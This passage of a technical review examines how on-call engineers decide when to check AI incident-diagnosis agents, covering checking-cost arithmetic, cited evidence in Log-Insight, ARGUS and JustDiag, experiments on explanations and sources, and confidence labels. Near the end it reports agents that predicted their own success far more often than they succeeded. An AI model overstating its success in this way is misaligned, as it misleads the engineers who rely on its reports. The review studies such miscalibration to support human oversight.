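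chance of error = *R* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *R*) × (1 − *q*)

Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time and the engineer's own first guess is right 70% of the time. An engineer who follows every diagnosis will be wrong in 10% of incidents. One who rejects a fifth of them at random, and goes with their own guess instead, will be wrong in 14%, because most of the rejected diagnoses were right. Rejecting diagnoses at random increases errors whenever the agent is more accurate than the engineer. This calculation assumes that people are no better than chance at picking which advice to reject. The nurse experiment suggests this is roughly true when people judge by impression.

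A check is different because it can tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one. It saves time only if the diagnosis is wrong and the check reveals it. Let *d* be the chance that a check catches a wrong diagnosis, *L* the minutes the engineer would lose by acting on it, and *c* the minutes the check takes. Checking pays, on average, when:

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the expected time saved by checking. If the loss is 40 minutes, the chance of catching the error is 75% and the agent is right 90% of the time, the expected saving is 0.10 × 0.75 × 40, or 3.0 minutes, so a two-minute check is worthwhile. If the agent is right 97% of the time, the saving drops to 0.9 minutes, which is less than the check takes. With these values, a two-minute check breaks even at an accuracy of about 93%.

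All the values in the table are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for on-call engineers.

| | *p* | *d* | *L* (minutes) | *c* (minutes) | Expected saving (minutes) | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate agent | 0.90 | 0.75 | 40 | 2 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Very accurate agent | 0.97 | 0.75 | 40 | 2 | 0.9 | No |
| Very accurate agent, riskier action | 0.97 | 0.75 | 120 | 2 | 2.7 | Yes |
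| Very accurate agent, quicker check | 0.97 | 0.75 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Fairly accurate agent, quick read for plausibility | 0.90 | 0.10 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.4 | No |

In this example, the half-minute read in the last row saves less time than it takes, because it rarely catches an error that sounds plausible. The row above it shows why it helps to make checks quicker, for instance by linking each claim to its source.

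An engineer can also reduce the delay from checking a diagnosis by doing it while another step is under way. If a restart takes three minutes and can't do any harm, the engineer can start it and test the diagnosis while it runs. A second responder can also run the check while the first prepares the rollback. In both cases, the check adds almost no time to the outage, so *c* is close to zero.

#### An average accuracy can mislead

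The formula uses the chance that this particular diagnosis is right, but a company usually knows only the agent's overall accuracy. Mistakes may cluster in unusual incidents. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time in routine incidents, which make up nine tenths of the total, and 79% of the time in the rest. With the other values unchanged, the two-minute check saves only 0.3 minutes in a routine incident but 6.3 minutes in an unusual one, so it is worth doing only in unusual incidents. The agent's overall accuracy of 97% would wrongly suggest that the check is never worth doing.

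An engineer who knew which kind of incident it was could skip the check in nine cases out of ten and still avoid most of the losses. But the lost cache looks exactly like heavy traffic, so the cases that most need a check may not stand out. It would make sense to look for signs other than the diagnosis, such as a combination of alerts the engineer has never seen or a recent change to the service's architecture. Either is a reason to check even when the agent's record is excellent.

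The likely losses from a wrong diagnosis may also be larger in unusual incidents, because the engineer has fewer other ideas to fall back on. Going by the estimates in the ARGUS interviews, a right diagnosis may save only two to five minutes on a routine alert, and a two-minute check would use up much of that. In an unfamiliar incident, the brief might save 20 or 30 minutes, so the same check would use up much less of the saving.

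#### People get worse at checking as the agent improves

The calculation also treats *p* and *d* as independent, but they are probably linked. People who seldom see a mistake may get worse at spotting one, as the recruiters' behaviour suggests and Endsley's automation conundrum predicts. If an agent's accuracy rose from 90% to 95% while engineers' chance of catching an error fell from 75% to 30%, they would act on a wrong diagnosis in 3.5% of incidents, up from 2.5%.

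People don't adjust their reliance much to accuracy. Tajima cites an experiment in which members of the public predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from an algorithm. They agreed with it about 75% of the time when the researchers said it was 60% accurate, and only about 82% of the time when the researchers said it was 95% accurate. Some of that agreement was coincidence, since people could reach the same answer on their own. Still, an engineering team that wants its checks to match the risk would do better to agree on a rule in advance than to rely on each engineer's sense of how good the agent is.

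Such a rule should also account for losses that an average does not show. Two wrong diagnoses that each waste 20 minutes count the same in the formula as one that wastes 40, but the longer outage may breach a contract or corrupt data that nobody can restore. A company facing those risks might reasonably require a check before any irreversible action, even if checking takes slightly more time than it saves.

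## Does cited evidence make engineers check or only accept?

Cited evidence seems to lead to both checking and unchecked acceptance. In experiments outside incident response, people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when the answers came with sources. But most people never opened a source, and adding a written explanation next to the sources removed most of the benefit. No published study seems to have recorded how often on-call engineers open the evidence in a brief.

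Citations could lead more engineers to check a diagnosis by making it quicker to do so. If each claim links to the log line behind it, an engineer can confirm in seconds what might otherwise take minutes of searching. But citations could also make a diagnosis look as if someone had already checked it, and engineers would then accept more diagnoses, right or wrong, without opening the sources. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research that supports both possibilities. They argue that sources make an answer easier to verify, while explanations may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Incident briefs usually contain both sources and explanations.

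### How Log-Insight presents its evidence

Log-Insight, a diagnosis system used at Huawei, makes its evidence unusually easy to check. Half an hour of an incident there can produce more than two million log lines, far more than a language model can read at once, so ordinary code does the first analysis. It samples the logs and sorts the sample into errors and successes, using rules that engineers have written for each service, such as that the flag F means failure. Where no rule exists, the code looks for an explicit error level or for words such as "timeout".

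The code then calculates, for each value of a field, such as a particular host address or client version, the share of error logs and the share of success logs that contain it. It raises a hint if the value appears in more than 1% of error logs and is more than three times as common there as in success logs. The language model uses these hints to write a ranked list of possible causes.

The final report's Forensic Evidence section shows each hint as the code computed it, with the field and value, the two shares and their ratio. The language model doesn't rewrite these figures, so it can't misquote them there. According to *Log-Insight*, an engineer can confirm them in under 30 seconds with a query to the log database.

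In one incident, the host address 10.140.111.13 appeared in 15.3% of error logs and in no success logs, which makes the ratio of the two infinite. In a sample of 1,000 logs of each kind, the engineer's query would find that address in 153 error logs and no success logs.

### How a true statistic can point to a symptom

The figures show that the host was producing errors and no successes, but not that the host was at fault. It might have a broken disk, or it might be healthy but depend on a database that has stopped responding, or serve only customers whose version of the app has a bug. The engineer's query would return the same numbers in all three cases. If the database or the app were the cause, replacing the host would only move the errors to the new one.

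A second hint from the same incident was that client version 12.11.30.303 appeared in 26.5% of error logs and no success logs. Even if every error on the host involved that version, another 11.2% of the error logs would involve it on other hosts, so a fault confined to that host can't explain all the errors.

A better query would count the host's errors by client version. If other versions are failing there too, the host or something it depends on is probably at fault. If only this version is failing, the version is the more likely cause. The query can't separate the two explanations if the host serves no other version. It takes hardly longer than the first query, but the report lists each hint separately, so the engineer has to think of it.

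The model's summary of the incident describes the version as "responsible for 26.5% of errors", but the code had shown only that the version appeared in that share of them. An engineer who confirmed the figure could easily believe they had also confirmed that the version caused those errors.

In terms of the checking formula, the 30-second query takes little effort but also has little chance of catching a wrong diagnosis, because repeating a count that code has already done will rarely give a different answer. If the rule that defines an error is wrong, a query that uses the same rule will repeat the mistake.

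Reading the hints can still help an engineer catch a wrong conclusion. Log-Insight's designers ran it ten times on each of 11 past incidents, and the report omitted the true cause in only four of the 110 runs. In some other runs, the code passed the right signal to the model, but the model ranked a different cause above the true one. The designers think this tends to happen when the right signal is a plain error code and another explanation is more interesting. An engineer who reads the evidence section might then notice that the strongest hint doesn't match the top-ranked cause.

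### What Huawei's engineers said

Huawei's operations team consistently said this openness about the statistics was the main reason they adopted Log-Insight. Engineers had been reluctant to act on a generated summary during an outage, and they valued being able to verify individual hints first. They also used the evidence section when they already trusted the conclusion, to get a general sense of the incident and decide what to investigate next. So evidence may help engineers start their own search even if nobody uses it to test the diagnosis.

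The designers don't report how many engineers gave feedback, how often anyone opened the section or ran a query, or whether a query ever led someone to reject a diagnosis. The 30-second figure is an estimate of what engineers can do, not a measured time. The feedback fits the hopeful prediction, but a team that found the percentages reassuring and seldom checked them could have given the same feedback.

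Peer reviewers don't always check references thoroughly, even though anyone can look them up and reviewers are supposed to examine them. In a survey of researchers for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Reviewers don't have an outage to end, but both they and engineers may assume that a reference wouldn't be there if it were wrong.

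### ARGUS's rules for evidence

ARGUS relies on instructions to the model, whereas Log-Insight relies on code. The model must cite retrieved evidence and list what is missing. If a search for similar past incidents finds nothing, the software also puts "(none available)" in that part of the prompt, so that the model is less likely to invent something.

Each item in the finished brief has a label showing whether it came from the alert, a runbook, a past incident, a background file or a live query. These labels are useful because only some items describe the current incident. For example, even an accurate record of last month's missing image tag is not evidence that a tag is missing tonight.

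For an alert about a workload, such as the replica mismatch, ARGUS's automatic check rejects the report unless the agent has retrieved the application's state and at least one confirming signal from logs, metrics or events. This stops the agent from basing a diagnosis on the alert's name alone. But the check doesn't require the agent to look for signals that would contradict the diagnosis.

The rules work fairly well. Senja and colleagues had raters judge whether cited evidence supported each factual claim in a brief's root-cause statement. Seven of the ten briefs met this standard fully and three partly. Briefs with better citation support weren't always more correct. Two of the three partly supported briefs got full marks for correctness, while the brief that left out the reference to configuration data had full support for the claims it made.

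The brief ends with a folded block called Evidence Coverage, which records failed queries but contained no warning about the deleted image. The block also lists the runbooks, past incidents and background files that ARGUS used, and the reason the investigation stopped.

Collapsing the block keeps the brief short, but the engineers most likely to open it are those who already have doubts. Some interviewed engineers wanted the names of affected resources to link directly to the relevant query or object, which would make checking quicker. The researchers didn't record whether anyone opened the block or followed up a citation in a live incident.

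### What a citation can establish

A citation may show that evidence exists, that it supports the claim, or that it rules out other explanations. Suppose a brief blames the replica alert on a missing image tag.

| What the citation establishes | Example | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence exists | The cluster recorded a failed download at 3:02 | Comparing the brief with the retrieved data, which software can do |
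| The evidence supports the claim | The event belongs to this deployment and reports that the tag was not found | Reading the event, which an engineer or a second model can do |
| The evidence rules out rivals | The container never started, so neither its health check nor its command can have failed yet | Knowing what the rival causes are |

Log-Insight's code makes sure the figures in its evidence section exist. Checking whether the evidence supports the diagnosis is harder to automate, though a second model can help. Liu and Gao tested how well language models check evidence when looking for security flaws in code. They gave the models notes from a code-analysis tool and falsified some of them. When a note falsely stated that a safety check was present, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced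 accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it.

The best remedy was to have the model verify each note in a separate step and then show it which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant. These results cover only models, but the engineers at Westermo had a similar worry about reports that describe something as normal. A company that uses a second agent to check citations should have it check the reassuring ones as well as the alarming ones.

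Neither Log-Insight's statistics nor ARGUS's rules ensure that the evidence rules out other possible causes. For that, a brief would have to list those causes and the evidence that would distinguish them.

### How JustDiag displays rival causes

*JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts with several candidate causes and breaks each one into smaller, testable claims. Specialised agents examine the telemetry and judge whether it supports each claim, contradicts it, or is insufficient to decide. The software then ranks the candidates by adding up the support for each cause's claims and subtracting the contradictions.

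The agent can mark a case as resolved, provisionally resolved, in need of more evidence, or stalled. Even for a stalled case, the engineer gets the leading explanation, other plausible explanations, any conflicting findings, the evidence that would distinguish between the causes, and suggested next checks.

In one incident, a surge of connections coincided with heavy load and signs of storage trouble. A version of the agent without these features marked the case as resolved and attributed it to saturated disks. JustDiag marked it as stalled. Its leading explanation was that the surge had overwhelmed the application, but it kept storage and memory problems as alternatives and named a check that could distinguish the two closest explanations. The version without the features cited real evidence about the disks, and an engineer who opened it would have found that it supported the diagnosis.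 But the engineer also needed to know that a surge of connections could cause the same symptoms.

Bi and colleagues compared the two versions on 66 real incidents from a large data centre. An AI judge scored the diagnoses against accounts written by site reliability engineers, and the average score rose from 51.0 to 57.7. The score for the quality of the reasoning record rose from 44.0 to 50.5, but this gain is less impressive because the scoring criteria favoured the kinds of record JustDiag is designed to produce.

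Showing rival causes may not be what improved the diagnoses. In a smaller test on ten incidents, removing the competition between causes slightly raised the diagnosis score, from 53.6 to 55.8. Removing the links to evidence lowered it only to 49.1, though the reasoning score fell much further, from 53.8 to 35.4. An agent can evidently write a fairly good diagnosis without showing what it is based on. Small differences mean little with only ten incidents, but they suggest that the main benefit of showing rival causes would have to come from what engineers do with them, which Bi and colleagues didn't test.

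JustDiag also took 457 seconds per incident on average, almost two and a half minutes longer than the simpler version. An engineer would have to read several explanations instead of one, and most engineers who tried ARGUS found even one too long. The extra explanations are most likely to be worth the time when two plausible causes call for different actions.

### Experiments with explanations and sources

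Controlled experiments can show whether people really accept fewer wrong answers when they have evidence. None of those described here tested on-call engineers.

#### When people can choose whether to check

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 members of the public each answered eight factual questions with an AI's help. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI was wrong on half of them. Each AI response included an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but didn't have to.

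| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Participants with no explanation or sources agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The useful comparison is therefore between the rows. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When people saw both sources and an explanation, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither.

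Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one every time they could. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may already have been more careful.

Sources also made people more confident in their own answers when the AI was wrong. On those questions, average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 without an explanation and 5.43 with sources. Sources therefore led some people to reject a wrong answer while raising the group's average confidence, as both predictions would suggest.

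*Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026; reprinted as a chapter in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*) found a similar pattern in a fact-checking experiment. The participants were non-experts who could easily inspect the evidence behind the AI's verdict. They relied on that evidence in every version of the experiment, but used it less often when they also had a written explanation. They went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. This is sensible if bad explanations look bad, but a fluent explanation of the wrong fault wouldn't prompt an engineer to check the evidence.

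#### When checking is the task

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation by another AI. The researchers told that AI to justify each fact whether or not it was right, but it sometimes objected to a wrong one.

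The researchers report each group's overall accuracy and how often it accepted the AI's answers. These averages and the 30% error rate together imply roughly the following.

| What people had | Time per correct judgement | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 60% | 2% |

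The explanation was the quickest to use but by far the worst at helping people catch errors. Participants who saw it didn't say they trusted it more than others trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they did trust the AI they were judging more. An engineer might likewise feel neutral about a brief's explanation while becoming more confident in its diagnosis.

People who read the paragraphs also rejected more right answers. How much that matters depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the same rates applied to an AI that was right 90% of the time. In 100 answers, people with the paragraphs would reject about 14 right answers and accept 2 wrong ones. People with the explanation would reject about 2 right answers and accept 6 wrong ones, which is half as many mistakes. During an incident, rejecting a right diagnosis means searching again, while accepting a wrong one may mean a harmful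 rollback, so the total number of mistakes isn't enough to choose between the paragraphs and the explanation.

The three groups were about equally accurate on simple facts, such as where a study took place, but people with the explanation were less accurate than those with the full article on answers that combined several facts. A diagnosis is usually closer to these combined answers, since it links several events in a chain.

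#### When the software has already found the mistake

Software did much of the checking in the most favourable result. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) showed people statements about visits to a shopping website. Some participants saw a panel next to each statement with the steps of the calculation behind it, such as "select mobile users in South Africa". Others saw computer code or no explanation.

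In the second of two experiments, 90 people rated each of the ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong, and these scored on average 1.63 without an explanation, 0.03 with code and −2.17 with the panel. The correct statements scored highest with the panel. Participants were much better at telling right from wrong with the panel, but the software had already marked each wrong statement in red, along with the step that contradicted it, so they only had to understand the mistake, not find it.

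The group that saw code had to find the mistakes alone, as an engineer with raw logs would, and on average couldn't decide whether the wrong statements were accurate. One wrong statement gave the share of visits that came from email among people aged 45 to 70, but the figure was really for all ages. An incident brief could make the same mistake by citing a correct error rate for the whole service as if it applied to one region. Software could mark that kind of mismatch in red, which would help an engineer. It would not flag the host address in Huawei's logs, because the address was correct.

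#### When checking is easier than solving

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants, published in 2023, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Participants solved mazes with simulated AI advice, and following a drawn route is easier than finding one.

Some diagnoses are much quicker to check than to make. If the diagnosis is a missing image tag, the engineer can look for the tag in the registry instead of investigating the alert from scratch. But if the diagnosis is a surge in traffic, the engineer may have to study several graphs and consider what else could have produced them, which takes nearly as much work as diagnosing the incident. A link to one of the graphs shortens the first step but not the rest.

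Expertise doesn't guarantee careful checking either. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) could trust wrong AI output too much when a helpful-looking diagram came with it. Engineers who are used to dashboards may read charts well, but a polished chart in a brief might still seem more authoritative to them than it should.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

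Another approach is to change when people see the diagnosis. Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a requirement to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. With AI, designers often hide the recommendation until the person has given their own answer.

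*AI Watchdog* describes cognitive forcing as a more reliable way to reduce automation bias than explanations, at least in tasks with a single decision. But people often dislike it, and the versions that reduce over-reliance most tend to be the most frustrating. In a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing may even have made automation bias worse.

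Making people work for the answer can also reduce their reliance on good advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment with 400 people that tested three interventions, one of which was AI advice that implied the answer without stating it. The interventions reduced over-reliance in some cases, but generally didn't make people better at accepting the AI's correct advice and rejecting its wrong advice. Similarly, the nurses who saw only annotations were less affected by the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong.

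#### Using disagreement to decide when to check

Making their own diagnosis first could still help engineers choose which of the agent's diagnoses to check. Suppose an alert has three possible causes, as the replica alert did in the ARGUS tests. The agent picks the right one 90% of the time, and an engineer who hasn't seen its diagnosis picks the right one 70% of the time. Assume their mistakes are independent and each wrong guess is equally likely to be either wrong cause.

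The engineer's first guess and the agent's diagnosis will differ in 35.5% of incidents. The agent will still be right in most of those, so an engineer who always stuck to the first guess would do badly. But the disagreements will include 85% of the agent's wrong diagnoses, so an engineer who checked only those incidents would have a chance to catch most of the agent's mistakes while checking about a third of all incidents.

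| | Share of all incidents | Share of the agent's wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer and agent agree | 64.5% | 15% |
| Engineer and agent disagree | 35.5% | 85% |

The benefit of comparing an engineer's own guess with the agent's diagnosis depends on their mistakes being independent. A lost cache that looks like heavy traffic may fool both the agent and a new engineer, and their agreement would then be falsely reassuring. An engineer who reads the diagnosis before guessing loses most of the benefit, because the guess is likely to follow it.

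Nobody seems to have tested asking on-call engineers for their own guess before showing them the AI's diagnosis. It would take little effort on a familiar service, where an engineer could write a one-line guess before opening the brief. But an engineer who doesn't know the service may have no useful guess, and the tool would be withholding its diagnosis from the person who needs it most. A company could instead show the evidence first and the diagnosis a moment later, or ask for a guess only before an action that is hard to undo.

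Reminding engineers that the agent can be wrong is easier but probably does less. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. More specific warnings look more promising. In another study they cite, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect its errors in three different tasks. A brief could note that the agent has mistaken a lost cache for heavy traffic before, which would also suggest what to check.

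### How closely the experiments resemble an incident

An ordinary incident brief is probably most like the condition that combined an explanation with sources people could choose to open. In that condition, people accepted 77% of wrong answers, compared with 78% when they had no support. The AI explanation that Irons and colleagues tested is more like a brief that an engineer reads on a phone, without easy access to the logs. Their three paragraphs are more like a page of relevant telemetry with no conclusion.

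The experiments probably overstate the value of sources in one respect. The links in the 2025 experiment mostly led to accurate pages that the AI hadn't written, so people who read them could find the right answer. But an agent writing an incident brief chooses which evidence to cite, and if its diagnosis is wrong, it may cite only evidence that supports that diagnosis.

Where the AI in these experiments made any mistakes, it was wrong 30% to 50% of the time. Engineers with a more accurate agent would see fewer errors and, if Endsley's automation conundrum holds, would probably open fewer links.

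Other differences favour the engineers. They know their systems better than the public knows obscure facts, they are responsible for the result, and they can run their own queries. They find out fairly soon whether a mitigation has worked, whereas participants in the 2025 experiment never learned whether the AI had been right. Engineers might therefore learn which citations to check more closely, provided someone tells them when a diagnosis that seemed to work was wrong.

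## Do confidence labels help engineers decide when to check?

A confidence label would help engineers decide when to check a diagnosis if it reflected how often diagnoses with that label are right. On-call engineers have commented in most detail on the label in ARGUS, which measures how well the agent gathered its evidence rather than how often its diagnoses are right. No published study seems to have tested whether labels lead on-call engineers to check the diagnoses that need checking, so the rest of the evidence comes from tests of AI models and experiments with the public.

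### What a calibrated label would be worth

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its diagnoses are right. For example, about three quarters of the diagnoses that a well-calibrated agent labels 75% are right.

Suppose an agent makes 100 diagnoses and 94 are right. It gives 80 of the 100 a confidence label of 99%, and 79 of those are right. It gives the other 20 a label of 75%, and 15 of those are right. As in the earlier checking example, a check takes two minutes and catches three quarters of wrong diagnoses, and each catch saves 40 minutes.

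| What the engineer checks | Minutes spent checking | Expected minutes saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 diagnoses | 200 | 180 | −20 |
| The 20 labelled 75% | 40 | 150 | 110 |

This agent is accurate enough that routinely checking its diagnoses is not worth the effort when they have no confidence labels. Labels let the engineer check one diagnosis in five, and the benefit of those checks is much greater than the effort they take.

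Useful confidence labels have to be calibrated and also separate the diagnoses that are likely to be wrong from the rest. If an agent got 94 of 100 diagnoses right and labelled all of them 94%, its labels would be perfectly calibrated, but the engineer wouldn't know which diagnoses to check.

Researchers often summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error. They group predictions by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Zero is perfect, but a low average can hide a serious problem in a small group. If the agent had labelled its 20 weaker diagnoses 95% instead of 75%, the calibration error would be only 0.042. Yet an engineer who believed the label would not check those diagnoses, because checking saves time only below about 93% confidence, and would lose the whole gain of 110 minutes.

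### PACE-LM

*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), by researchers mostly at Microsoft, was an early attempt to produce calibrated confidence for incident diagnoses. GPT-4, the best AI model tested, identified the right root cause in 43.4% of incidents, and its mistakes were hard to spot. In one incident, machines became unreachable after an operating system upgrade. GPT-4's diagnosis of outdated firmware was plausible, but the real fault was in how the operating system assigned processors to groups.

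The method has four steps.

1. Software retrieves the past incidents most similar to the current one, about 15 on average, with their known root causes.
2. GPT-4 writes several analyses of whether those incidents contain enough evidence to judge the current one, and answers yes or no after each. The share of yes answers is the first score.
3. GPT-4 compares the proposed root cause with the past incidents and rates its truthfulness, its support in the record and its level of detail. The average rating is the second score.
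4. An optimisation step converts the two scores into a confidence level, using the settings that gave the lowest calibration error on 2,000 other incidents.

The method needs only the incident description and the proposed cause, so it can assess any agent's diagnosis. On 3,000 test incidents, its calibration error for GPT-4's root causes was 0.082, compared with 0.261 for the second score used directly. Removing the first score, which rates whether GPT-4 knew enough to judge, but keeping the optimisation step raised the error to 0.157. When the past incidents offered little evidence, GPT-4 tended to rate wrong causes too high and right ones too low.

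People then reviewed the causes with a confidence of 80% to 100% and found 86% of them clearly similar or very similar to the true cause. The confidence scores were therefore about right, but roughly one in seven of these diagnoses did not match the true cause that closely. With the values in the example above, a two-minute check on one of these diagnoses would save 4.2 minutes on average. Engineers could have used the scores to decide which diagnoses to set aside, but not when to stop checking.

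Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to grade most of the causes as correct or incorrect by comparing them with the engineers' own findings. If GPT-4 made the same mistake when grading a cause and when estimating confidence in it, the calibration would look better than it was. They didn't test what engineers did with the confidence scores.

### Newer ways to estimate confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence label is to ask the agent how sure it is, but the answers are often far too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. Asking an agent to look for bugs in its work gave the best calibration.

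Stated confidence may also barely change when the agent is wrong. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), five models' average stated confidence ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 and differed little between correct and incorrect decisions. If every brief showed "90%", engineers would soon stop reading the label.

Other researchers train the confidence estimate on outcomes. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates an agent's chance of success from the record of its whole run instead of its final answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent to predict, at each step, whether it will succeed, so that it can decide whether to continue, verify or ask a person for help. Both approaches need many runs with known outcomes, which are hard to get for incidents.

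A company can hide low-confidence diagnoses instead of labelling them. Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes an early system that listed the five code changes most likely to have caused an incident. In tests on past investigations, the list contained the root cause 42% of the time. Meta chose to hide low-confidence answers. This spares engineers some false leads, but it also hides any correct suggestions among those answers, perhaps in the unfamiliar incidents where engineers need help most.

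### How ARGUS computes its label

A prototype of ARGUS asked the model to rate its own confidence. Senja and colleagues dropped this score because it was uncalibrated and varied between runs of the same scenario. They replaced it with a fixed rule based on the share of the agent's live queries that succeeded and how many of three other sources (runbooks, similar past incidents and background files) contributed.

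| Live queries that succeeded | No other source | One other source | Two or three other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Very Low | Low | Low |
| Some, but under 60% | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 60% or more, but not all | Medium | High | High |
| All | High | High | Very High |

The table below shows the labels the rule gives for the ten test scenarios. The last two columns show the final scores for correctness and for how well the cited evidence supported the diagnosis.

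| Scenario | Successful queries | Other sources | Label | Correct | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High error rate | 20 of 20 | 3 | Very High | Partly | Partly |
| Missing image tag | 2 of 2 | 3 | Very High | Fully | Fully |
| Automatic scaling at its limit | 4 of 4 | 3 | Very High | Fully | Fully |
| Failed job | 10 of 10 | 3 | Very High | Fully | Fully |
| Machine not ready | 7 of 11 | 3 | High | Fully | Partly |
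| Storage filling up | 7 of 8 | 3 | High | Fully | Fully |
| Application crashing repeatedly | 6 of 6 | 3 | Very High | Partly | Fully |
| Broken health check | 3 of 3 | 3 | Very High | Fully | Fully |
| Messaging data out of sync | 11 of 13 | 1 | High | Fully | Partly |
| Unsupported size suffix | 5 of 5 | 3 | Very High | Fully | Fully |

Seven diagnoses are labeled "Very High" confidence and three "High". Both partly correct diagnoses are labeled "Very High", so an engineer who checked only the "High" ones would have checked three fully correct diagnoses and missed both flawed ones.

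Ten cases are too few to conclude that diagnoses labeled "Very High" are flawed more often than those labeled "High". If the label were unrelated to correctness, both flawed diagnoses would still fall among the seven "Very High" ones 47% of the time. The label fits the evidence scores better, since six of the seven "Very High" diagnoses have full support, compared with one of the three "High" ones. But a pattern at least that strong would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

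Under the rule, the label in these ten scenarios depends on whether any query failed. When storage was filling up, ARGUS had already found the cause in the logs and the deployment specification when Kubernetes refused one incidental lookup, and that refusal lowers the label to "High". When the application kept crashing, ARGUS missed a reference to separate configuration data, but the label is "Very High" because every query it made succeeded. The rule can't lower the label for a query the agent never made, or for one to a system it isn't connected to, such as the Amazon account with the clean-up rule.

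Complete evidence does not guarantee a correct diagnosis in other systems either. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that found the exact root cause in 45% of scored investigations. Its average score for groundedness, meaning how well valid evidence supported its claims and reasoning, was 80%. Groundedness was higher for incidents involving the release of AI models than for slow performance (72% against 61%), but the agent found the exact cause slightly less often (38% against 41%).

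An agent can also reach a correct diagnosis without enough evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes an agent that correctly reported a mismatch between two settings without retrieving one of them. A label that rates the evidence should be low for this correct diagnosis.

### What engineers made of the label

Of the six engineers who discussed ARGUS, two found its confidence label useful because it distinguished briefs with complete evidence from those with gaps caused by missing permissions or credentials. Three either ignored the label under stress or considered it harmful. Senja and colleagues attribute the split to a misunderstanding. The label describes the quality of the evidence, but the engineers who dismissed it wanted to know whether the diagnosis was correct. The word "confidence" suggests the latter, so a label such as "Queries completed: 7 of 11" would be harder to misread.

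The engineer who feared that a brief could steer the whole team wrong was worried that a high-confidence label shown early would make responders consider fewer explanations. An agent may have a plausible hypothesis long before it finishes investigating. In a recent set of about 100 incidents, Diviner took a median of 7 minutes to produce its first useful hypothesis with medium confidence, while its completed investigations typically took about 15 minutes. Showing the hypothesis at 7 minutes gives responders a head start, but a label at that point can't reflect evidence the agent has yet to collect. Ghosh and colleagues have the agent mark each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved, and keep the unresolved tests visible.

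Several ARGUS engineers proposed that software should be able to lower the label when evidence is missing, but never raise it above what the evidence supports. The current rule doesn't quite do this. If every live query succeeds and only a runbook matches, the label is "High", but it rises to "Very High" if the software also finds a similar past incident, even though that incident is not evidence about the current one.

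A label that is too low also causes problems. In two experiments in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), an underconfident AI led people to disregard more of its good advice, so using it improved their accuracy less. If refused lookups that don't affect the diagnosis lower the label often enough, engineers may waste time checking sound diagnoses or learn to ignore the label. The engineers' proposal would work best if software lowered the label only when the missing evidence could change the diagnosis, but that is harder to judge than whether a query failed.

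### What people do with a confidence score

Even a calibrated score may not change decisions much. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibrating the forecasts cut the calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but this alone didn't bring people's decisions closer to the forecasts. One explanation is that people discount high probabilities. Under the researchers' formula, a person treats a stated 90% as about 79%.

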